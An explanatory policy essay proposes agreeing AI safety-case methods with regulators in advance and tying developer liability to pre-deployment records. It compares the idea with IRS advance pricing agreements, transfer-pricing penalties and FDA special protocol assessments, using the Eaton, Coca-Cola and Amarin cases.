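# Agreeing AI safety-case methods in advance and tying liability to pre-deployment documentation

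## What a safety case is and what agreeing its method in advance would mean

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil installations write them for their regulators. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been trying to write them for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time.

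Before testing begins, a developer and a regulator could agree on how the developer will assess a model. The law could then use the records of that assessment to decide who pays, and how much, if the model later causes harm. Tax authorities already use versions of both arrangements for the prices that related companies charge one another. Nobody seems to have published a proposal to apply the tax approach to AI safety cases, although most of the pieces exist separately.

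### The four parts, with an example

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objective, argument and evidence, and sketches one for an imaginary model. The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the case holds. In the sketch, the model has a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and is open to anyone with a free online account. A second AI system monitors the traffic and flags suspected misuse to staff. The scope also assumes that the model will improve after release, allowing for a year of better prompting and surrounding software, and for some further training. Once that allowance runs out, the developer has to write a new case.

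The objective is what the developer must show. In the sketch, it is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because its abilities fall short of a list of red lines. The evidence includes the expert consultation used to set the red lines, a report by outside testers who tried to get dangerous behaviour out of the model, and the results of evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or is prevented from doing. Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

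The evaluations in this example produce scores on tasks, but the objective is a yearly probability of mass death, which none of the tests measures. The developer has to argue from the scores to that probability, and a sceptical reader should probably examine this step most closely. This step also separates a safety case from a checklist. A developer who has run every recommended test still has to explain why the results mean that the risk is acceptable, to a reader who starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

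The objective can be a principle instead of a number, such as the one used in British safety regulation that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, explain that under this principle an operator may stop adding precautions when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A regulator and a developer who adopted that objective would argue more about which precautions are practicable and less about probabilities.

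### From reactors to language models

According to NEI Magazine's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, a 1957 fire in a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale in England led to Britain's first nuclear installations law and its first nuclear inspectorate. Safety cases were formally introduced in the nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 barred everyone except the state's Atomic Energy Authority from running a reactor without a licence, and it required the minister to attach whatever conditions seemed necessary for safety.

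Today those conditions include a duty to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence in its guide for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), but leaves the format to the operator. The regulator uses "safety case" to mean the whole body of safety documents about a plant, whereas Buhl and colleagues mean a single report. A court judging a developer by "the safety case" would need to know which meaning applied.

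Other industries later adopted safety cases, mostly after disasters. The consultancy Risktec, in *Regulatory reform*, credits the chemical plant accidents at Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976 with spreading the practice to major hazards across Britain and Europe. Before that, companies had mostly assured safety by following fixed design rules, which critics said gave them little reason to think through the dangers of their own plants. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases work. They say most practitioners consider them effective, but some critics think they create false assurance.

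The idea reached frontier AI in 2024. In March, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) set out a framework for arguing that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The paper by Buhl and colleagues followed in October. The UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, made safety cases a research agenda that year. The developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind added them to their safety policies.

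OpenAI went further in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had already introduced.

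Researchers at the AI Security Institute concede that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier AI system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that nuclear and aviation practice relies on stable designs and known ways of failing, whereas an AI model's abilities emerge unpredictably from training and its behaviour varies with the prompt. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list several open problems, including how to word the top-level claim, how to quantify confidence in an argument, and how far evaluation results generalise.

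Feakins and colleagues have a different complaint, that AI researchers borrowed the name "safety case" and left out much of the practice. In aerospace, they argue, an engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, with testing as one step among many. AI safety cases mostly start from a finished model and rely on evidence that it does nothing bad in tests. If this criticism is right, an agreement that covered only the tests just before deployment would settle the less informative part of the case.

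### The scheme in four steps

Put together, advance agreement and liability by the record would run like this:

1. The developer and the regulator agree a method: which harms to assess, which tests to run, who runs them, and what results would count as too dangerous. They also write down the conditions on which the agreement rests.
2. The developer, or an outside assessor, runs the method and records what happened, including failed runs and departures from the plan.
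3. The developer deploys the model.
4. If harm follows, a court or regulator judges the developer's liability with the help of that record.

The record in the second step is what lawyers call contemporaneous documentation. People write it when they make the decision, before anyone has challenged them, so they have less chance to shape it to fit a defence. Buhl and colleagues already suggest something close to the fourth step when they note that regulators could use a safety case afterwards to assess whether a developer was negligent. The proposal here adds a link back to the first step, so that a developer would know before testing what a faithful record would be worth.

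Agreeing a method in advance gives more certainty but takes away some of the freedom that makes safety cases attractive. Buhl and colleagues find that fixed rules give consistent enforcement and more legal certainty, but go out of date and can lock in poor practice, while safety cases let the developer choose whatever method suits the system. Feakins and colleagues object to a related idea, turning safety-case arguments into standards, because they think a safety case should keep changing with the system. Setting conditions under which the agreement lapses could probably meet that objection, and the sketch for the imaginary model already does this by limiting improvement after release.

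### Method, result and decision

"The regulator approved it" could describe three different promises, one of which is agreement on the method. Suppose the worry is that a model might help an untrained person grow a dangerous pathogen. The regulator might agree to the laboratory tasks, the number of participants, the amount of effort put into drawing out the model's full ability, and the score that would count as an unacceptable risk. It could not fairly complain later that the tasks were the wrong ones, but it could still object if the developer ran them carelessly, left out the bad runs, or released a different model from the one it tested.

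Agreement to the *result* goes further, because the regulator accepts that the model scored below the line. Agreement to the *decision* is permission to deploy. A regulator might accept a passing result and still refuse permission because a new danger had turned up elsewhere, or might permit a model that crossed the line because its safeguards looked strong. The scheme above needs only agreement to the method, which is the smallest of the three commitments and the easiest to make honestly before the results exist.

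None of these promises settles who pays for an accident. In the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, for example, Parliament dealt with permission and payment separately. An operator needed a licence and had to keep to its conditions. The operator also had a duty to ensure that no nuclear occurrence on the site injured anyone or damaged their property, and the section creating this duty does not mention reasonable care. With a few exceptions, an operator who had kept every condition of its licence would still have owed compensation for such harm.

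### What the law can do with a record

A developer might follow an agreed method faithfully and deploy a model, which a criminal then uses to shut down a hospital's computers. If the hospital sues, how the record affects the developer's liability depends on the rule the court applies.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The hospital would have to show such a failure, and the record is evidence on that point, though it may not settle it. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. The court found a breach of the duty of care even though going without one was common practice, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost for lack of one. Unless a statute said otherwise, a court could likewise find an agreed AI method unreasonable even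 if everyone had followed it.

Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. The hospital would need to show that the model caused its loss, but the developer's careful testing would not be a defense.

Legislators can also attach a specific legal effect to the record:

- A safe harbour protects a party from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions, which here would be agreeing a method and following it.
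- A rebuttable presumption is weaker. The court must conclude that the developer took reasonable care unless the hospital disproves it.
- An affirmative defence leaves the proving to the developer. If the developer proves that it followed the method, the claim fails or shrinks even if everything the hospital alleges is true.

These overlap in practice (a legislature can write a safe harbour as an affirmative defence), and the main difference is often who has to prove what. This matters because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. A hospital trying to disprove a presumption would have to find faults in tests it never saw.

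The effect of good records could also depend on the kind of payment. Compensation covers the victim's loss. Punitive damages, which courts, particularly American ones, sometimes add, punish especially bad conduct. A regulatory fine goes to the state and can be due even when nobody has been hurt. Under the 1965 Act, for instance, running a reactor without a licence could bring a fine of up to £500 and up to five years in prison, even if there was no accident. A legislature could therefore let good records cancel the fine or the punitive damages but still require compensation. Tax law has a similar rule, called penalty protection, under which good records remove a penalty but the underlying tax remains due.

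### What each side wants from it

Developers want to know in advance what will satisfy the authorities. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane, asks the US Congress for mandatory national rules, including common testing and independent-assessment requirements, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). OpenAI also hopes that standards will create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

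Competition is part of the motive. When OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on AI capabilities in November 2026, it cited how its own pause in training that September had set it back against rivals, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). These are one company's public positions, and Lehane's essay does not mention liability, so reading them as support for the whole scheme would overstate them.

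Regulators want information, because developers know far more about their models than any outsider does. Buhl and colleagues suggest that even a regulator with no power to block a release could learn a lot from reading safety cases. Regulators also want evidence they can compare between companies. If each developer negotiated its own tests, passing results from two companies might be hard to compare.

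People whom an AI system might injure want to avoid harm and to be compensated if it happens, but they are also the most likely to be absent when the method is agreed. Kierans and colleagues argue that the present secrecy around safety testing makes it hard to establish liability after harm, so better records could help victims who can obtain them. Kierans and colleagues also expect good documentation to reduce liability for responsible developers. Documentation can do both up to a point, but if a record excuses a developer from compensation, the injured person bears the loss unless an insurer or the state covers it.

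Whether the scheme is worth having depends on three questions. Can a regulator and a developer agree a method when researchers have not settled how to word a safety case's main claim? If they can, should a developer that keeps a faithful record get relief from penalties, a presumption of reasonable care, or freedom from paying compensation? And what happens to the agreement when the risk estimate it relies on, such as a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a disaster, is very uncertain?

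## How tax law agrees methods and rewards records

A multinational group usually consists of many separate companies in different countries, which sell goods, services and licences to one another. Suppose a foreign parent makes a blender for $60 and sells it to its own American distributor, which resells it for $100. Ignoring other costs, the group earns $40 whatever the parent charges the distributor. But if the parent charges $65, the distributor declares $35 of profit in the United States, and if it charges $95, the distributor declares only $5. Since both companies have the same owner, the group can pick the price that puts more of the profit where tax is lower.

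Most countries respond with the arm's length standard, which requires related companies to report the income they would have earned if they were unrelated. In the United States, section 482 of the Internal Revenue Code lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, recalculate the income of companies that depart from this standard. Anyone can look up what unrelated companies pay for a commodity such as copper, but there may be no comparable sale to look up for the right to use a secret drinks recipe, and the company may learn the IRS's view only years later, in an audit.

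An advance pricing agreement is a contract between a company and a tax authority that fixes the method for setting these prices for several years. Misey, in *The IRS Updates The Advance Pricing Agreement Procedures*, gives the example of an American distributor that agrees to report a cost of goods between $9 and $10 each year, unless its operations change materially. In return, the IRS promises not to adjust the price, charge a penalty or even audit the issue, though in practice it keeps a limited right to check.

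### The application

The IRS's *Procedures for Advance Pricing Agreements* (2015) still governs the American programme. A company can begin with informal talks, even anonymously, but nothing officials say at this stage binds the IRS. In harder cases, such as those involving patents and other intangible property whose ownership has moved within the group, the company must send a memorandum before it applies. It then submits a full application and pays a fee, which was $60,000 for a standard case in the 2015 text.

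The company itself proposes the method. It describes what each member of the group does, which assets it uses and which risks it bears. It applies the proposed method to the last three years of figures and to forecasts, so both sides can see what the method would produce. It also supplies a draft agreement, with every departure from the IRS's model text marked. An officer with personal knowledge of the facts signs the application under penalty of perjury.

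The application must also explain how the company searched for independent businesses to compare itself with, how many it rejected at each stage, and why. Without this explanation, a company could quietly drop every business whose profits made its own look low. An AI developer's record of discarded test runs would serve the same purpose.

The IRS accepts only arrangements that already exist or that the company has firmly committed to, not ones it is merely considering. An agreement about a model that nobody has trained yet would therefore be more speculative than anything the tax programme allows, unless it covered a method the developer already used on its existing models.

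Most applications also involve a foreign tax authority. The IRS prefers this, because an agreement with the United States alone does not stop the other country from taxing the same profit. The two authorities negotiate with each other. The company can withdraw at any time before it signs, and the IRS can refuse to begin or continue. The company has no administrative appeal against an IRS refusal.

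### From comparable companies to a range

American regulations require the company to choose the "best method" for setting prices, meaning the one that gives the most reliable measure of an arm's length result on the facts, rather than follow a fixed ranking of methods. The most common choice is the comparable profits method, which compares a company's profits, rather than its prices, with those of independent companies doing similar work. According to the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2026), this method (or its international equivalent) was used for 86% of the transactions in goods and intangible property and 83% of those in services in the agreements signed in 2025.

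The parties generally test whichever related company has the simpler business, because it is easier to find a match for a distributor than for the product's inventor. They take independent companies' accounts from commercial databases like Standard and Poor's Compustat and adjust them for differences in items such as inventory and unpaid bills. They usually compare operating margins (operating profit divided by sales).

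Suppose the search for companies similar to an American distributor produces nine, with these operating margins:

0.5%, 1.4%, 2.0%, 2.8%, 3.4%, 4.1%, 5.0%, 6.2%, 9.0%

When the comparisons are imperfect, as they nearly always are, the regulations ordinarily use only the interquartile range, roughly the middle half of the results. The bottom of the range is the lowest figure with at least a quarter of the results at or below it. Two of the nine companies make up only 22%, so the bottom is the third-lowest figure, 2.0%. The top is the lowest figure with at least three quarters of the results at or below it, which is the seventh, 5.0%. The median is 3.4%. A distributor that earns anything from 2% to 5% is at arm's length, and one that earns 1% is not, even though one of the nine independent companies earned less.

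The regulations exclude the outer results because an extreme margin is more likely to reflect a difference that nobody noticed or adjusted for. The range is a convention for coping with imperfect data and doesn't give the probability that a price inside it is correct.

The agreement must also specify what happens if a result falls outside the range. The IRS describes some agreements that move the company's result to the nearer edge and others that move it to the median, either for a single year or over the whole term. For a distributor reporting 1%, the first rule would raise the margin to 2% and the second to 3.4%. Agreeing on the rule is much easier before anyone knows whether the company will miss the range.

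### Critical assumptions

Nobody can foresee everything that will happen to a business over five years or more, so the parties write down their assumptions. The IRS defines a critical assumption as a fact whose continued existence matters to the reliability of the agreed method. The fact may concern the company, a third party, the industry or the wider economy. The model agreement assumes no material change in the company's business or in its tax and financial accounting. Some agreements with foreign authorities also include an assumption about the company's profitability.

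If the distributor in the example started making its own blenders, the nine independent distributors would no longer be a good guide to its proper margin. Although the company would have done nothing wrong, the IRS would have to cancel the agreement unless both sides agreed to revise it. The IRS treats this situation quite differently from dishonesty, and much of the difference is in the date from which the company loses its protection.

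| What goes wrong | What the IRS does | When the change generally takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| A critical assumption fails | Cancels, unless both sides agree a revision | Start of the tax year in which it failed |
| The governing law changes materially | Cancels, unless both sides agree a revision; the new law overrides any conflicting terms | Start of the year in which the new law takes effect |
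| The company makes a material mistake or misstatement, or files its annual report late | May cancel, or may waive cancellation if the company shows good faith and reasonable cause and accepts the corrections | Start of the year to which the fault relates |
| The company commits fraud or disregards the rules | May revoke | First day of the first year covered |

An honest company whose business changes therefore keeps the benefit for the earlier years, while a fraudulent one can lose it for every year. An agreement on AI testing would similarly need to distinguish a developer whose model turns out to have an unexpected ability from one that knew about the ability and hid it.

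Critical assumptions are only useful if somebody notices when they fail. In tax, the company is usually the first to know, and the IRS mainly finds out from the annual report. Whether a change is "material" can also be disputed. For example, a distributor that opens a small repair workshop has changed its business, but probably not materially.

### Reports, audits and renewal

Each year the company reports how it applied the method, again under penalty of perjury. If it later finds the report materially wrong or incomplete, it has 45 days to amend it. Moses (2026) reports in *APA Results Should Make Sense Annually, IRS Official Says* that the IRS will now expect the results of new agreements to comply with the method every year, which would presumably leave less room to offset a bad year against a good one.

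The IRS can still audit the company, but only to check whether it kept to the agreement's terms, reported accurately, used the right data and did the arithmetic correctly. The IRS can correct the result and collect more tax while leaving the agreement in place, but it cannot replace the agreed method partway through because it prefers another.

The IRS encourages companies to apply for renewal at least nine months before an agreement's last year ends. It may accept a shorter application if the facts, law and economic conditions are substantially the same. Renewals made up 55 of the 110 agreements signed in 2025. Repetition helps most in renewals, because the parties have several years of reports showing how the method worked.

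Agreements and applications are confidential, and the public gets only yearly statistics. This secrecy is contentious in European disputes over favourable tax rulings. The IRS and the company generally cannot use an agreement as evidence about a year, issue or person it does not cover. A liability scheme could hardly copy that rule, because the hospital or family suing an AI developer would not have been a party to the agreement.

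### How long it takes

In 2025, companies filed 178 complete applications and the IRS signed 110 agreements, ending the year with 622 applications pending. At that pace, the IRS would need more than five years to clear the backlog, even if nobody else applied. The agreements signed that year took a median of 41.6 months. New agreements took a median of 45.9 months and renewals 38.4, only 7.5 months less.

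Staffing is part of the explanation. The number of people handling these cases fell from 126 in 2024 to 108 in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Advance Pricing Agreement Backlog Grew After Departures* (2026). The office signed 156 agreements in 2023 and 142 in 2024.

The delay makes the agreements less "advance" than their name suggests. A tax year counts as a future year if the company submits its complete application no later than its tax return for that year. While the application is pending, the company must show each year how the proposed method would apply to its actual results. By the time the two sides sign, they may well have seen three years of results. The IRS tries to leave at least three years of the term after signing and often lengthens the term to do so, which helps explain the average term of six years. Nearly a quarter of the 2025 agreements also applied to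 earlier years.

One reason the IRS gives for settling these questions early is that neither side fully knows yet what the answer will cost. But by the time an agreement is signed, part of its term has typically passed, and the reason no longer holds for those years. This may be tolerable in tax, because the method also has to produce sensible figures for the years still to come. It would be a serious flaw in AI testing, since a developer who already knew a model's scores could argue for whichever tests it had passed. Three and a half years is also far longer than the gap between frontier models.

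The IRS rarely revokes or cancels a signed agreement. From 1991 to 2025 it signed 2,676 and revoked or cancelled 11, about 0.4%. That figure excludes agreements that the parties revised instead of cancelling, as well as the 324 applications that companies withdrew before signing. The low rate shows that companies and officials can work under these agreements, but it is weak evidence that the agreed methods produced the right prices.

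### What good records are worth

The IRS has signed a few thousand advance pricing agreements in 35 years, so most related-company pricing takes place without one. In those cases the company chooses its own method, files its return and waits to see whether the IRS objects. Section 6662(e) of the Internal Revenue Code gives it a strong reason to keep records.

If the IRS increases a company's income because its related-party prices were wrong, the company owes the extra tax and interest. It may also owe a penalty, which is a percentage of the tax it underpaid:

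- The penalty is 20% if the net adjustment for the year exceeds $5 million or 10% of the company's gross receipts, whichever is smaller.
- The penalty is 40% if the net adjustment exceeds $20 million or 20% of gross receipts, whichever is smaller.

(Separate thresholds apply when a single price is wildly wrong, for example when it is at least double the correct one.)

To avoid the penalty on the net adjustment, the company must show that it chose and applied its pricing method reasonably. When it filed its return, it must already have had documents explaining the method and why it chose it, and it must hand them over within 30 days of a request. Treasury Regulation 1.6662-6(d) describes what these documents should contain, including the methods the company considered and rejected, the comparable companies, and any relevant data it obtained between the end of the year and the filing of the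 return. A company without these documents cannot use the general defence of reasonable cause and good faith.

Suppose the American distributor had sales of $1 billion and reported an operating profit of $10 million, a margin of 1%. The IRS accepts the nine comparable companies but notes that 1% is below the range. Under the regulations, the IRS ordinarily adjusts a result outside an interquartile range to the median, here 3.4%, which gives a profit of $34 million. The adjustment is $24 million, and at the federal corporate rate of 21% the extra tax is $5.04 million. Since $24 million is above the $20 million threshold, the penalty is 40% of that tax, or about $2.02 million.

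The distributor owes $5.04 million plus interest if its records are good, and about $7.06 million plus interest if they are poor or were written a month after it filed. Good records written on time save the company $2.02 million, though they don't reduce the tax itself.

The outcome is quite sensitive to the reported margin:

| Reported margin | Adjustment to the median | Extra tax | Penalty without good records |
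|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | $24 million | $5.04 million | $2.02 million |
| 1.5% | $19 million | $3.99 million | $0.80 million |
| 1.9% | $15 million | $3.15 million | $0.63 million |
| 2.0% | None | None | None |

The last two rows differ by a tenth of a percentage point, which adds $3.15 million to the tax bill. Any company that can estimate the range will aim to land just inside it. A pass mark in an AI evaluation would create the same temptation, with less reason to think that a model that barely passed was acceptable.

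Requiring the study to be written before the company files its tax return guards against hindsight but does much less to prevent bias, because an adviser paid by the company can write a flattering study just as easily before filing as after. Requiring the company to explain why it rejected other methods helps somewhat, because it gives an auditor specific reasoning to challenge.

According to the IRS, a complete application for an advance pricing agreement counts towards the documentation requirement for the years it proposes to cover. A company that sets out its method openly therefore gets some credit for documentation even if it and the IRS never sign an agreement.

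### Eaton and the errors it reported

The industrial manufacturer Eaton had two agreements with the IRS, covering 2001 to 2010. According to Justia's *Eaton Corp. and Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2022), the agreed method set prices in two steps, and after a few years Eaton reviewed its records and found inadvertent errors in its calculations. Eaton told the IRS and corrected the errors, but the IRS decided that they justified cancelling both agreements.

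The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit sided with Eaton in August 2022. Judge Nalbandian (2022), in *Eaton Corp. and Subsidiaries v. CIR*, treated the agreements as contracts and described the IRS's conduct as an effort "to circumvent basic contract law". The IRS therefore had to prove it had grounds to cancel them, and it failed, as EY's *Sixth Circuit sides with Eaton in appeal from Tax Court* (2022) explains. The corrected mistakes were not material enough to justify cancelling the agreements, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Inadvertent Taxpayer Errors Not Grounds for IRS to Cancel Transfer Pricing Agreements* (2022). The court also gave Eaton relief from double taxation, which the Tax Court, the specialist trial court for federal tax disputes, had refused.

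The IRS also sought penalties of 40%. It lost that claim too, but according to EY it lost on procedural grounds, because after the trial it had based the claim on a new assessment. The penalty ruling therefore gives little guidance on when a company that corrects its own errors deserves a penalty.

If the IRS had won on cancellation, every company with an agreement would have had a reason not to check its old calculations too closely. The decision protects this self-checking, which an AI regulator would also want to encourage. But a regulator that must prove its grounds before it can leave an agreement may be slow to act on a danger it only suspects, and that delay could do more harm in AI than in tax, where the IRS risks only some lost revenue.

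### Coca-Cola and the method nobody promised

Coca-Cola lost a much larger case by relying on an agreement that covered less than it needed. In 1996 the company and the IRS signed a closing agreement, a contract that settles a dispute about particular tax years. The agreement used a formula known as 10-50-50 to divide profits between the American parent and the foreign affiliates that make the concentrate for its drinks. An affiliate kept a profit equal to 10% of its sales and split the rest equally with the parent. On sales of $100 and a profit of $60, for example, the affiliate would keep $10 plus half of the other $50, or $35.

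The closing agreement settled the years up to 1995, but Coca-Cola kept using the formula. For 2007 to 2009 the IRS dropped it and compared the affiliates with independent Coca-Cola bottlers, as Thomson Reuters describes. This attributed far more profit to the United States. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Will Coca-Cola’s $9 Billion Transfer Pricing Tax Court Loss Be Overturned*, the IRS's adjustments came to $9 billion of income over the three years, nearly $8 billion of it from Ireland and Mexico. The Irish affiliate had reported an income tax rate of 1.4%.

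In 2020 the Tax Court held that the IRS had not abused its discretion. The 1996 agreement "says nothing whatever" about the pricing policy for years after 1995, according to the judgment quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Do Investors Understand the Stakes of Coca-Cola’s $18B Tax Case?*. The agreement did restrict penalties in later years if Coca-Cola kept to the formula, but it did not promise that the IRS would accept the formula.

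The difference can be worth billions of dollars. Coca-Cola has had to pay $6 billion in tax and interest and could owe another $14 billion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *DOJ Urges Coca-Cola Court Against Relying on 3M Tax Dispute Win* (2026). *Coca-Cola takes its fight with the IRS to federal appeals court* (Revell, 2026) also estimates the total at $20 billion.

On appeal, the company calls the IRS's change of method a "classic bait and switch". The complaint has some merit, because the IRS had tolerated the formula for years, and a company might reasonably take that as acceptance. The counterargument is that the two parties could have written the formula into an agreement about future years and did not. Moses (2026) reports in *11th Circ. Judges Question Coke's View Of IRS As Arbitrary* that Eleventh Circuit judges heard the appeal on 25 June 2026 and questioned both sides on whether the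 IRS had acted arbitrarily. No decision has turned up in news coverage since.

Under current law, a regulator's silence does not settle the method for later years. An AI developer would be in much the same position as Coca-Cola if its regulator had accepted its tests for one model and did not object to the same tests on the next two. The developer would need the agreement to name the later models, or at least to describe the kind of model it covered.

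### What the tax arrangement relies on

This is possible because independent companies trade with one another and many of them publish accounts. The IRS and a distributor may argue about which nine companies to use, but either side can look up those companies' actual margins. Where good comparables are scarce, as with Coca-Cola's brands and recipes, disputes are longer and far more expensive. An AI regulator would have no database of similar models with known rates of catastrophe.

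Repetition matters nearly as much. A distributor buys the same kind of goods from its parent thousands of times a year, so the parties can test the method on past figures, see how it works in practice, learn from small errors and renew it. When a safety case covers an event with a one-in-ten-million chance of happening each year, they have no errors to learn from until the event happens.

Tax mistakes are also reversible. If a company reports too little income, it can pay the difference with interest, and if Coca-Cola wins its appeal, the government can return the $6 billion. So it makes sense to agree the method in advance and leave the result open to correction. The same approach would work for some AI harms, such as a faulty coding tool that costs its customers money, but no later adjustment can compensate somebody who has died.

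The IRS can check what companies tell it, although it has few staff for the sums involved. The 108 people who work on these cases, 30 of them economists, can demand documents and consult the same databases as the company, and the law treats false statements in an application as perjury. Even so, they typically take years to finish a case. A new AI regulator would start with fewer experts in a less settled subject, and the developer would control access to the model as well as the records.

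Tax law and AI regulation also differ in whose money is at stake. When the IRS promises not to contest a method or gives up a penalty, the government bears the cost and no third party loses a claim. An AI regulator could also give up its own fines, but compensation belongs to the people the model has injured.

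## How medicine and nuclear regulators agree assessment methods

Drug and nuclear regulators also settle parts of an assessment before anyone knows the results, even though, unlike a tax authority, they can't undo their worst mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for drug trials under a 1997 law.

### Agreeing a drug trial before it starts

A company that wants to sell a new drug must usually run large trials to show that it works. If the FDA decides afterwards that the company measured the wrong thing, the company has wasted years of work, and patients have taken risks for little benefit. A special protocol assessment is a procedure for settling the main features of such a trial beforehand. According to the FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), it works like this:

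1. The company normally meets FDA officials first, to discuss the planned trial and how it fits into the drug's development.
2. The company submits a complete protocol, which is the detailed plan of the trial, together with specific questions. It justifies the dose, the comparison treatment and the endpoints (the outcomes the trial will measure), and explains how it will limit bias and handle missing data.
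3. FDA reviewers aim to reply within 45 calendar days. If they need advice from outside experts or another part of the agency, they aim to reply within 45 days of getting it.
4. The FDA sends a letter recording what it accepts and what it doesn't. A company that fails to get an agreement can revise the protocol, ask for a meeting, or run the trial anyway.

The FDA works much faster than the IRS does on pricing agreements, though the gap is smaller than it appears because much of the discussion happens before the 45 days begin. The FDA also keeps the task small by considering one protocol at a time and concentrating on critical elements such as who may enter the trial, the dose, the endpoints and the planned analysis. If the company sends unsolicited revisions during the review, the FDA ordinarily treats the request as withdrawn, and a revised protocol starts a new 45 days.

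The FDA refuses requests about clinical trials that have already begun, meaning the company has started screening or enrolling patients. Tax law has no such cut-off. An AI regulator would want the FDA's rule but would find it harder to enforce. Enrolling patients leaves dated records at many hospitals, whereas a developer can run an evaluation privately in an afternoon and then propose it as new.

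The FDA agrees only to the method. It warns companies that it may still refuse to approve the drug, or even to accept the application for review, after a trial that followed the protocol exactly. It also doesn't promise that one successful trial will be enough. A drug could meet every agreed endpoint and still be rejected because of its side effects.

### When the FDA can withdraw

After testing begins, the law allows changes to the agreement only if the company consents in writing or the director of the FDA's reviewing division finds that a "substantial scientific issue" has come to light since testing began. The issue must be essential to judging whether the drug is safe or whether it works.

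The FDA's examples include a new safety concern about the drug or its class, data that cast doubt on an agreed endpoint, and a major shift in how doctors diagnose or treat the disease. False or missing information in the company's submission can also count. If the company makes a substantive change to the protocol without agreement, the FDA no longer considers itself bound.

The director must offer the company a meeting to discuss the scientific issue. FDA policy is to give the company written reasons and a chance to respond before the director decides, and the company can appeal within the agency afterwards. The procedure doesn't compensate the company for a trial it has already paid for.

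The FDA treats an issue as identified after testing began whether it arises from new data or from a re-evaluation of existing knowledge, so a company bears some risk that officials will later interpret much the same evidence differently. While the agency was revising its guidance, the trade association BIO (2016) asked it to explain "substantial scientific issue" more fully.

Between 1997 and 2016 the FDA's drug centre issued more than 1,000 of these agreements and rescinded less than 1% of them, so companies can generally rely on them. But the ground for rescinding an agreement is broad enough that a company could lose it after a successful trial, as Amarin did.

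### Amarin's fish-oil trial

Amarin makes Vascepa, a purified fish oil that lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. According to a court declaration by Rosebraugh, the FDA approved it in July 2012 for people with very high triglycerides, for whom the main worry is inflammation of the pancreas. Amarin also wanted to sell it to the much larger group whose levels were high but below 500 milligrams per decilitre. For these patients, treatment was meant to prevent heart attacks and strokes.

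Amarin and the FDA agreed the design of the ANCHOR trial, in which researchers gave Vascepa to patients already taking statins and measured their triglycerides. Triglycerides served as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. A trial that counts heart attacks needs many more patients and several more years.

In 2011 Amarin announced that ANCHOR had met its main endpoint. But NEJM's *FDA Advisory Panel* (2013) reports that on 16 October 2013 FDA advisers declined to recommend the wider use without a trial of cardiovascular outcomes. On 29 October Amarin disclosed that the FDA had rescinded the agreement. BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013) reports that the agency no longer considered a change in triglycerides sufficient to show that a drug reduced cardiovascular risk in these patients.

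A group made up mostly of Amarin investors asked the FDA commissioner to reverse the decision and sought an independent review of the three cardiovascular outcome trials that the agency's reviewers had cited (BioCentury, *Group petitions FDA to overturn rescission of ANCHOR SPA*, 2013). The reviewing division refused to restore the agreement in January 2014, and Amarin's shares fell 24% in a day (BioCentury, *FDA declines to reinstate Vascepa SPA*, 2014).

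The FDA then rejected the wider use because it was unsure that lowering triglycerides reduced cardiovascular events, according to Midpage's *Amarin Pharma, Inc. v. United States Food & Drug Administration* (2015). Amarin sued for the right to tell doctors about its evidence anyway. In August 2015 a federal judge ruled that the company could make truthful and non-misleading statements about the unapproved use, according to Justia's *Amarin Pharma, Inc. et al v. United States Food & Drug Administration* (2015). The two sides settled in March 2016.

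By then Amarin (2015) was awaiting results from a larger trial, REDUCE-IT, which counted heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular events. In 2018 the company reported about a quarter fewer events among patients taking Vascepa than among those taking a placebo. In December 2019 the FDA approved the drug for many patients at high cardiovascular risk.

REDUCE-IT does not fully vindicate Amarin, because the benefit had little connection with how low patients' triglycerides fell. In 2022, researchers testing another triglyceride-lowering drug, pemafibrate, found no reduction in cardiovascular events. Some scientists also suspect that the mineral oil in REDUCE-IT's placebo made Vascepa look better than it was. The FDA therefore had good reason to distrust the endpoint, even though the drug probably helps. If it does, the FDA's caution also had a downside, because many patients waited another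 six years for an approved treatment.

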